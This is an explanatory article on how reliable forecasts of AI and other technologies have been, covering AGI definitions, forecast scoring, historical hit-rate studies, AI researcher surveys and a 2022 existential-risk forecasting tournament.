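# How reliable are forecasts of AI, and how seriously should extreme scenarios be taken?

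## What do AI forecasts predict, and what makes a scenario extreme?

AI forecasters try to estimate how artificial intelligence will develop, how quickly people will adopt it, and how it will affect economies, governments and perhaps the survival of humanity. They use surveys of researchers, prediction markets (where people bet on events), models that extend trends in computing power, and written stories about the future. Their answers differ by decades. Some expect machines more capable than any human expert before 2029, while others expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did.

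Part of that gap comes from real disagreement about the world, and part comes from people answering different questions or readers mistaking a story for a prediction.

### What a forecast can be about

Most of the dates in the news are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. There is no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions, which don't all describe the same kind of thing. One requires AI that can do "most economically valuable work". Another, for "transformative AI", requires a change in society at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever the system's abilities.

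AI forecasts predict three different things: what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, and what follows from that use. Sarma and colleagues treat these as stages. A capability exists as soon as any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include that capability. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states are large enough to measure.

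Diffusion, economists' term for the spread of a technology through firms and society, can be slow. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread faster because companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though that figure measures deployment rather than productivity. Computer scientists mostly forecast capabilities and economists mostly forecast economic effects, so a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both come true. A system with a harmful capability can still do damage before many people use it.

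Wording alone can move a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the similar-sounding "full automation of labor". Definitions can also include price. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents results from a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. For this panel, AGI means a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

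In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) point out that people who fear AGI as a threat to human existence and people who expect it to be an unmixed good agree that it will transform society. Sceptics doubt that it will, and Fisher and Severini attribute this doubt less to technical facts than to different beliefs about how technology changes history.

### Forecasts, scenarios and dates

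A forecast is a statement about the future that someone can later check, ideally with a date and a probability. A question resolves when its answer is settled, and some AI questions are easy to resolve. For example, anyone who predicts the longest software task that AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 can check the result on a published benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. The arrival of AGI is much harder to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether more than half of its panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus write concrete criteria instead. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the websites' predicted dates earlier than those from surveys, because narrow criteria are easier to meet than broad ones.

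A scenario is a connected story of how events could unfold. The best known in this field is *AI 2027*, which a research group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes rapid progress to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers tried to describe what they thought most likely on the large points, such as timing and government involvement. He said they then filled in many details they knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals the AIs would have.

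A carefully built scenario can be more likely than any other single path and still probably not happen, because every step in it has to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

Forecast dates can be misread in a similar way. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has an even chance of having happened. A forecaster might give a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 47% spread over later years and "never". The mode is then 2027, and the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while putting the odds at four to one against the milestone arriving then. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines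 forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objected that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared its old mode with newer median figures. This made the group's change of mind look larger than it was, since the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028 when the AI 2027 scenario appeared.

Many forecast dates also depend on a condition that people often leave out when they repeat them. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%. Since mid-2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have also assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government intervening to slow it.

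### Probabilities and how to score them

If an event given a 90% chance doesn't happen, that alone doesn't refute the forecast, which allowed a 10% chance of that outcome. Forecasts have to be judged over many events, by how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. This match is called calibration. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

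The Brier score accounts for this because it also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81 (0.9 squared) on that question, while one who gave it 60% scores 0.36.

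| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Moving from 60% to 90% improves the score by 0.15 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.45 if it does not, so the bolder forecast improves the expected score only when the true chance is above 75%. Honest forecasts also get the best expected score. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*.

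In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025 (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). AI reached it in July 2025, so the Brier score on that question was about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. One miss does not prove bad calibration, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Several misses in the same direction would be stronger evidence, but they would count for less than independent misses because forecasts about the same technology tend to go wrong together. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself.

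Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 12 of 40 similar building projects finished on time, the base rate for the next one is 30%. This approach is called the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case at hand, such as the site and the contractor.

Forecasts of AI can differ widely depending on whether they start from past technologies or from current systems. A forecaster who compares AI to electricity will expect decades between adoption and economic effect. One who studies current systems may point to their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Williams notes that the time horizon at 50% success on certain software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since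 2019 and every three to four months since 2024.

Pooling several people's probabilities into one number hides how much of the doubt comes from each person's uncertainty and how much from disagreement between them. A pooled 50% can come from a group in which everyone says 50%, or from one in which half say 5% and half say 95%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, found that individual experts' uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation in the panel's AI forecasts.

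### Three meanings of "extreme"

People call an AI scenario extreme because they think it's improbable, because few forecasters believe it, or because its consequences would be enormous. Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others. The term "extreme scenario" best fits an outcome far outside the ordinary range in speed or consequence, in either direction. "Extreme view" fits a forecast far from most others, whatever outcome it describes, and neither term implies that the outcome is improbable.

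Superforecasters thought the olympiad medal was improbable, but daily life changed little after it happened. Other outcomes would have huge consequences, yet most forecasters regard them as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to place AI's effect by 2040 on a scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their impact on society. On average, the experts gave 35% to a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% to something on the scale of agriculture, and 11% to something comparable to the rise of humans. That puts 70% of their probability at the level of electricity or higher. Expecting AI to matter as much as electricity is therefore an ordinary opinion, even though it means expecting vast change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor even count electricity as a "normal" technology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as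 Normal Technology*.

An extreme view can concern a fairly contained event. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. A panelist who answered 2% would have stood far from the others, on a matter that would leave most people's lives unchanged. (AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of the problems in 2026.)

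How extreme a view is depends on whose views it is compared with. Murphy and colleagues observe that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, so a forecast that stands out on the panel may seem ordinary at an AI company. It also depends on the date, because an unchanged view can become less extreme as other people's views shift. In the summer of 2025, the superforecasters' most common choice on Silver's scale was "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards. By the following spring, it was "technology of the century".

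Fast scenarios usually combine several claims, and a critic can accept some of them. Williams separates the claims that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that society will change radically soon after that. Each covers both what will happen and how fast. Narayanan, for example, expects that even full automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause abrupt change.

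A halt in progress would also be extreme. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon grows sixteenfold in 28 months. Someone who expects the AI systems of 2029 to do no more than those of 2026 is predicting a sharp break with the recent past, even if the forecast sounds cautious. AI research has been through dormant periods before, called AI winters, and Sarma and colleagues consider another one plausible. They name a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes. The financial consequences could be severe, since the chipmaker Nvidia alone drove more than 15% of the gains in US stocks in 2025, according to the Stanford study that Constantin (2026) describes in *Stanford AI100 report*. But even if capabilities stopped improving, firms could spend years finding uses for the systems they already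 had.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Later that month, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance that AIs would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put it at 10 to 20%. According to Constantin, the Stanford study concluded that scaling (training ever larger models on ever more computing power) was already running into limits.

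## How often have past technology forecasts come true?

Most forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, but people have published predictions about other technologies since the 1960s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. A few researchers have counted how many of these predictions came true, and their results range from 14% to 76%, partly because they judged the forecasts by very different standards.

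### The largest count

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is the largest of these checks. Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, did it for a foundation that wanted to know how far to rely on long-range forecasts when choosing what to fund. The study covered 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, two NASA studies of space technology, and United Nations reports on population, farming and economic growth. Her team could check 435 of the forecasts against what had happened.

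A forecast succeeded if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, if a forecast made in 1990 predicted an event in 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. For a 30-year forecast, the margin was nine years either way. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it.

About 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The rate varied by field and by the method that the forecasters used:

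| Group | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| **By field** | | |
| Demographics | 56 of 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 47 of 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 10 of 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 17 of 91 | 19% |
| **By method** | | |
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
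| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

(Two other methods had fewer than ten forecasts each.)

The poor result for expert opinion is a weaker argument for following trends and ignoring experts than it seems. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a single report, which the research organisation RAND published in 1964, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA document. Mullins was therefore comparing documents almost as much as methods, and the RAND panel may have chosen harder subjects. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins co-wrote, found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. In the 2018 data, however, experts did badly at both, and only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts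 in the statistical analysis had come true at any date.

To judge whether 35% is good, Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. She assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period, worked out what share of that period the allowed window covered, and averaged over forecasts of different lengths. Her evidence doesn't show that expert opinion did better than guessing, although she concluded that every method did. She included expert opinion because its success rate was not significantly below 21%, which is not evidence that it was higher.

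Mullins also found that events came early about as often as they came late. For most methods, the average error was within a year and a half of zero. The exception was again expert opinion, where events arrived about six years sooner than predicted. But researchers can measure timing errors only for events that happened, so these figures cover 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. Suppose forecasters expect ten inventions in 2000, but three arrive in 1995, three arrive in 2005 and four never arrive. The six measurable errors average zero, even though the forecasters were too optimistic overall.

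Some events recorded as arriving early had happened before the forecast was made. The RAND panel predicted in 1964 that soldiers would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. The forecasters presumably knew about the bazooka, so they probably had something else in mind. Mullins set aside 12 forecasts with extreme errors before running her tests, and in five of them the recorded event came before the forecast. All 12 had counted as failures.

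### Why computing forecasts did better

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight judges with scientific and industrial experience rate each forecast on a five-point scale. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts averaged "Okay", the second-highest grade, or better. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

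About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory found a similar gap in military technology. They collected 81 forecasts, mostly for 2020, that five authors had made in the 1990s, one of them in a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were half right, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication, command systems and cyberwarfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but their data didn't explain why.

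Albright's explanation is that computing already had a steady trend that forecasters could follow. By 1967 computers had been getting more capable and cheaper for years. A forecaster could assume that this would continue and predict what people would do with a machine that cost a tenth as much. The trend also helped sustain itself, because cheaper equipment let more people experiment and find improvements. Forecasters had no comparable trend to follow for human hibernation.

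This is plausible, and Kott and Perconti suspect something similar, although they call the reasons for their own result "far from obvious". Computing forecasts may also have been easier to get right. "Pervasive business use of computers" may already have seemed a safe bet in 1967, when large companies were buying them. Nobody asked other informed people at the time how likely they thought each of the 100 innovations was, so we can't tell how much of the 80% was foresight.

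The better record of computing forecasts is some reason to take forecasts of AI's abilities more seriously than forecasts in fields such as new weapons. It is less reason to take forecasts of AI's economic effects seriously, since Mullins found that forecasts about the economy had the worst record.

The 76% average for military technology also needs care, because Kott and Perconti used a much more lenient test than Mullins did. They counted a technology as available if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, put it on sale, or used it experimentally. It did not have to be common, and they did not mark a forecast down if the technology arrived ten years early. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". Some of the forecasts nearly contradicted each other, which made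 it almost certain that some would be correct. One author expected no laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft, while two others expected an airborne laser that could destroy other aircraft.

### Does accuracy fall with distance?

Studies disagree on whether technology forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look. Fye and colleagues found, in figures that Kott and Perconti quote, that 38 to 39% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Mullins applied the same 30% rule to a new set of documents and found no fall among long-range forecasts. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 36% for longer ones.

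The success rate is steady partly because the rule allows a wider window for longer forecasts, which makes them easier to get right. In Mullins's model of guessing, a ten-year forecast has a 12% probability of succeeding by chance, and a 30-year forecast has a 32% probability. The ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as chance, while the longest did little better than chance.

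The two studies also report different success rates for long-range technology forecasts. The rate was 14% beyond ten years in Fye and colleagues' study and 37% at ten years or more in Mullins's. The same firm produced both figures using the same rule, so the choice of documents can apparently more than double the result.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on expert judgment gives a cleaner test, because his forecasters stated probabilities for fixed periods. In 2015 he and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious. Few of his own long-range questions had been scored by then. The questions about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons could all be scored by 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues,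 2024) reported the results.

In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same and also estimated the chance that various borders would change or regions would secede. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with those of a baseline that gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the baseline has an unfair advantage.

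| Question and period | Events that happened | Forecasters' Brier score | Baseline's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' errors grew with distance on both subjects, partly because longer periods leave more to get wrong. More borders change in 25 years than in five, for example, and the baseline's error grew too. The gap between the two columns is therefore a better measure of skill. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the baseline's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, their error was still clearly lower than the baseline's after 25 years.

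Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast their subject better than other forecasters did, but specialists in border disputes did not. Over 25 years, these proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. A related analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), found that the proliferation specialists had the advantage at every probability a decision-maker might choose as the threshold for acting. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialist knowledge helped with proliferation but not border disputes because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the causes of secession are much less settled.

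This evidence shows that some long-range forecasts can beat a simple baseline, but not how often they do. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters "a sporting chance", and they admit asking easy questions about a calm period. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to choose from 11 probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero.

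A forecaster can build a good record by giving low probabilities to rare disasters, and can keep it until one occurs. In 1997 the same forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The proliferation specialists put it at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73.

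### How far to trust the hit rates

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), advised against drawing major conclusions from its results. In his review of long-range forecasting, he found that most past exercises share the same weaknesses, each of which affects how to interpret a hit rate.

Many forecasts are too vague to mark as right or wrong. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another was that there would be a central data store with "wide access", which could describe the internet of the 1970s or the 2000s, depending on how many users count as wide. Mullins used a dictionary to define such terms, in which "several" meant four to ten and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. Even so, 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least moderate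 interpretation, and stricter or looser readings could have raised or lowered her success rates. Her team also left out the 43% of usable forecasts that they could not verify, and nobody knows whether those were more or less accurate.

Few of the forecasters gave probabilities. If they were 90% sure of predictions that came true 37% of the time, they were badly overconfident, but if they gave each one a 40% chance, they were almost perfectly calibrated. Under Mullins's rules, any forecast with a probability of at least 60% counted as a plain statement that the event would happen, so a forecaster who said 60% was scored the same as one who was certain.

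Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception, because they gave some indication of their confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list of 100 innovations. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave the innovations on the first list a more than 83% chance, though he allows for other readings. If they had given each of those a 90% chance, with 45% coming true, their Brier score would have been about 0.45. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored a better 0.25.

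A hit rate also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A forecaster can score well by predicting only what everybody expects. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a simple extension of past trends or with a poll of educated people taken when the forecasts were made, but most of the older forecasting exercises include no such comparison. He finds Mullins's model of random guessing unconvincing. Tetlock's questions are more informative because every forecaster answered the same ones and the researchers could calculate how well a simple rule would have done.

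Finally, most of the forecasters had little to gain from being accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the forecasts. Some forecasters had other aims. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, note that a technology forecast can succeed without being accurate. For instance, a report that warns of a food shortage may persuade governments to prevent it.

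Forecasts might be more accurate when the forecasters expect to be scored. In Tetlock's later tournaments, about a year before a question closed, superforecasters still did much better than chance, while ordinary forecasters were close to chance. But most of the questions covered one to six months, so the results don't show how well anyone can forecast a decade ahead.

### What a 37% success rate supports

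Suppose someone predicts in 2026 that AI will pass a milestone in 2036. Under Mullins's rule, the forecast succeeds if the milestone arrives between 2033 and 2039. Based on her 37% success rate for technology forecasts, a reader who knew nothing else about the forecaster or the milestone could conclude that the forecast will probably miss. That is a good reason to doubt the date and to be wary of any plan that works only if the date is right.

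The other 63% includes arrival before 2033 as well as after 2039, so the 37% figure is not a reason to expect the milestone late or never. Across all fields, about 35% of Mullins's forecasts came true on time, and roughly another 20% came true outside the window. The remaining 44% had not come true when her team checked, or had wrongly predicted that something would stay the same. More than half of the predicted events therefore happened at some point, and those that missed the date were not consistently late.

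Sceptics can't take the 63% as their own success rate either. Every forecast in Mullins's data predicted that something would happen, so the data don't show how often people are right when they predict that something won't happen by a given date, as in "AI will not pass this milestone before 2050".

A critic of an AI forecast can also cite a base rate of 14%, which Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts beyond ten years, while a supporter can cite Albright's 80% for computing. The first figure is the share of events that happened close to the predicted date, and the second is the share of innovations that had arrived by the end of a 33-year period. The 14% is therefore more relevant to a claim that AI will reach some level in a particular year, and the 80% to a claim that it will do so within a few decades. Both come from small and unusual collections of forecasts, so neither should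 count for much against good evidence about the case at hand.

These studies also start from lists of predictions, so they leave out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, and point out that an army can suffer as much from a weapon it never imagined as from one it wrongly expected. Forecasters could get three-quarters of their predictions right and still miss the development that mattered most. Catastrophes and sudden jumps in technology need separate base rates, drawn from what happened rather than what people predicted.

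## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

People have been forecasting AI for about as long as they have been trying to build it, and for decades their best-known mistakes overestimated progress. Since about 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Their record on AI's social effects is mixed, and nobody can yet score their forecasts of catastrophe.

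### Misses in both directions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

For a 2012 review, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and recent predictions were similar to ones that had already failed. This suggests that forecasters were following a habit more than the evidence. However, the collection probably overrepresents people who expected human-level AI early, because someone who expected it in 300 years had little reason to publish a date.

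Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton's forecast of what AI would be able to do has held up better than his conclusion that training should stop.

Forecasts from a 2021 contest erred in the opposite direction and were too low. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had superforecasters predict how well the best AI systems would do by June 2022 on two benchmarks, MATH (problems from contests for strong high-school students) and MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects). According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected a score of about 13% on MATH and thought anything above 20%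 was extremely unlikely, but the best system scored 50%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the result was 68%.

Steinhardt's own expectations for MATH had been even lower. In mid-2022 he made new forecasts for July 2023 and did much better. The MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. So at least one forecaster corrected a large error within a year, though on benchmarks where he had already seen scores improve.

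### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, using many of the same questions each time. In 2016, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared their median dates with events up to 2023. By his count, the researchers had dated six milestones too early and six too late. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it could. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been confident that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

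According to Planned Obsolescence, AI progressed more slowly in games and robotics than the researchers expected, and faster in language and programming.

The even split between early and late also depends on when Alexander looked, because nobody can show that a distant date was too late until the event happens. In 2016 the median forecast was that AI would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2023 that forecast was still unresolved. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so the forecast was about 40 years too late.

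AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. This time, when Alexander checked in 2023, he found that nine milestones had come sooner than the researchers expected and none had come later. But no milestone could have been late yet, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024.

The stronger evidence against the 2022 forecasts is that the researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If their probabilities had been sound, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have come that early. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI had beaten leading poker players in 2019, for instance, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT then reached five more milestones within about three months of the survey, when the researchers had expected them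 to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected the milestones also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that many respondents give whatever waiting time sounds reasonable for the difficulty of the problem, regardless of the year in which they are asked. Someone who always answers "six years" will seem far-sighted if the event is seven years away and foolish if it is three months away. If respondents did this consistently, their predicted dates would have been six years later in 2022 than in 2016. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and no shift.

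The surveys are weakest on the date of human-level AI, the forecast that people quote most. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. It asked others when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median was 2138. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 77 years later. In the 2023 survey the dates were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years.

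Alexander's explanation is that most of these researchers worked on narrow technical problems and had no settled view about human-level AI, so the wording helped create one. Their answers can also change quickly. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the equivalent date from the previous year's survey.

The published median also depends partly on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysts then have to fit a curve of probability over time to each set of three and combine the curves, and both steps take judgement.

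In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, about 28 years before the median date and less than two years after these specialists were surveyed. The result doesn't strictly contradict the forecast, because a median of 2054 is compatible with some chance of success by 2026.

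### The 2022 tournament

The most careful test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up its biological questions with the Institute, the 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects related to global risks. They first forecast alone, then joined teams, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds.

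The organisers could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so they paid for other things, such as persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events and accurate guesses about what other participants would say.

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. The QuALITY benchmark tests understanding of long texts.

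| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts came closer all four times. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to one, which would be strong evidence that they understood AI progress better. But the same advances in language models drove all four results. If the four count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by roughly three to one.

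The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

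However, neither group's typical member beat the very simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked terribly for the AI benchmarks. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was still no sign that it beat extending the current trend.

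Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend on training AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. A leak in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released, at $63 million.

### Forecasts of extinction

The tournament became best known for its estimates of disaster, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

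| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups agreed fairly closely on questions with a clear historical record, such as global warming. They disagreed most about AI, and four months of argument hardly changed either group's views. Doubt about whether AGI would arrive explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI existed by 2070, their median estimate of AI-caused extinction rose only to 1%.

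Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of his fellow superforecasters thought the latest progress was one more round of hype. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions to settle the important ones.

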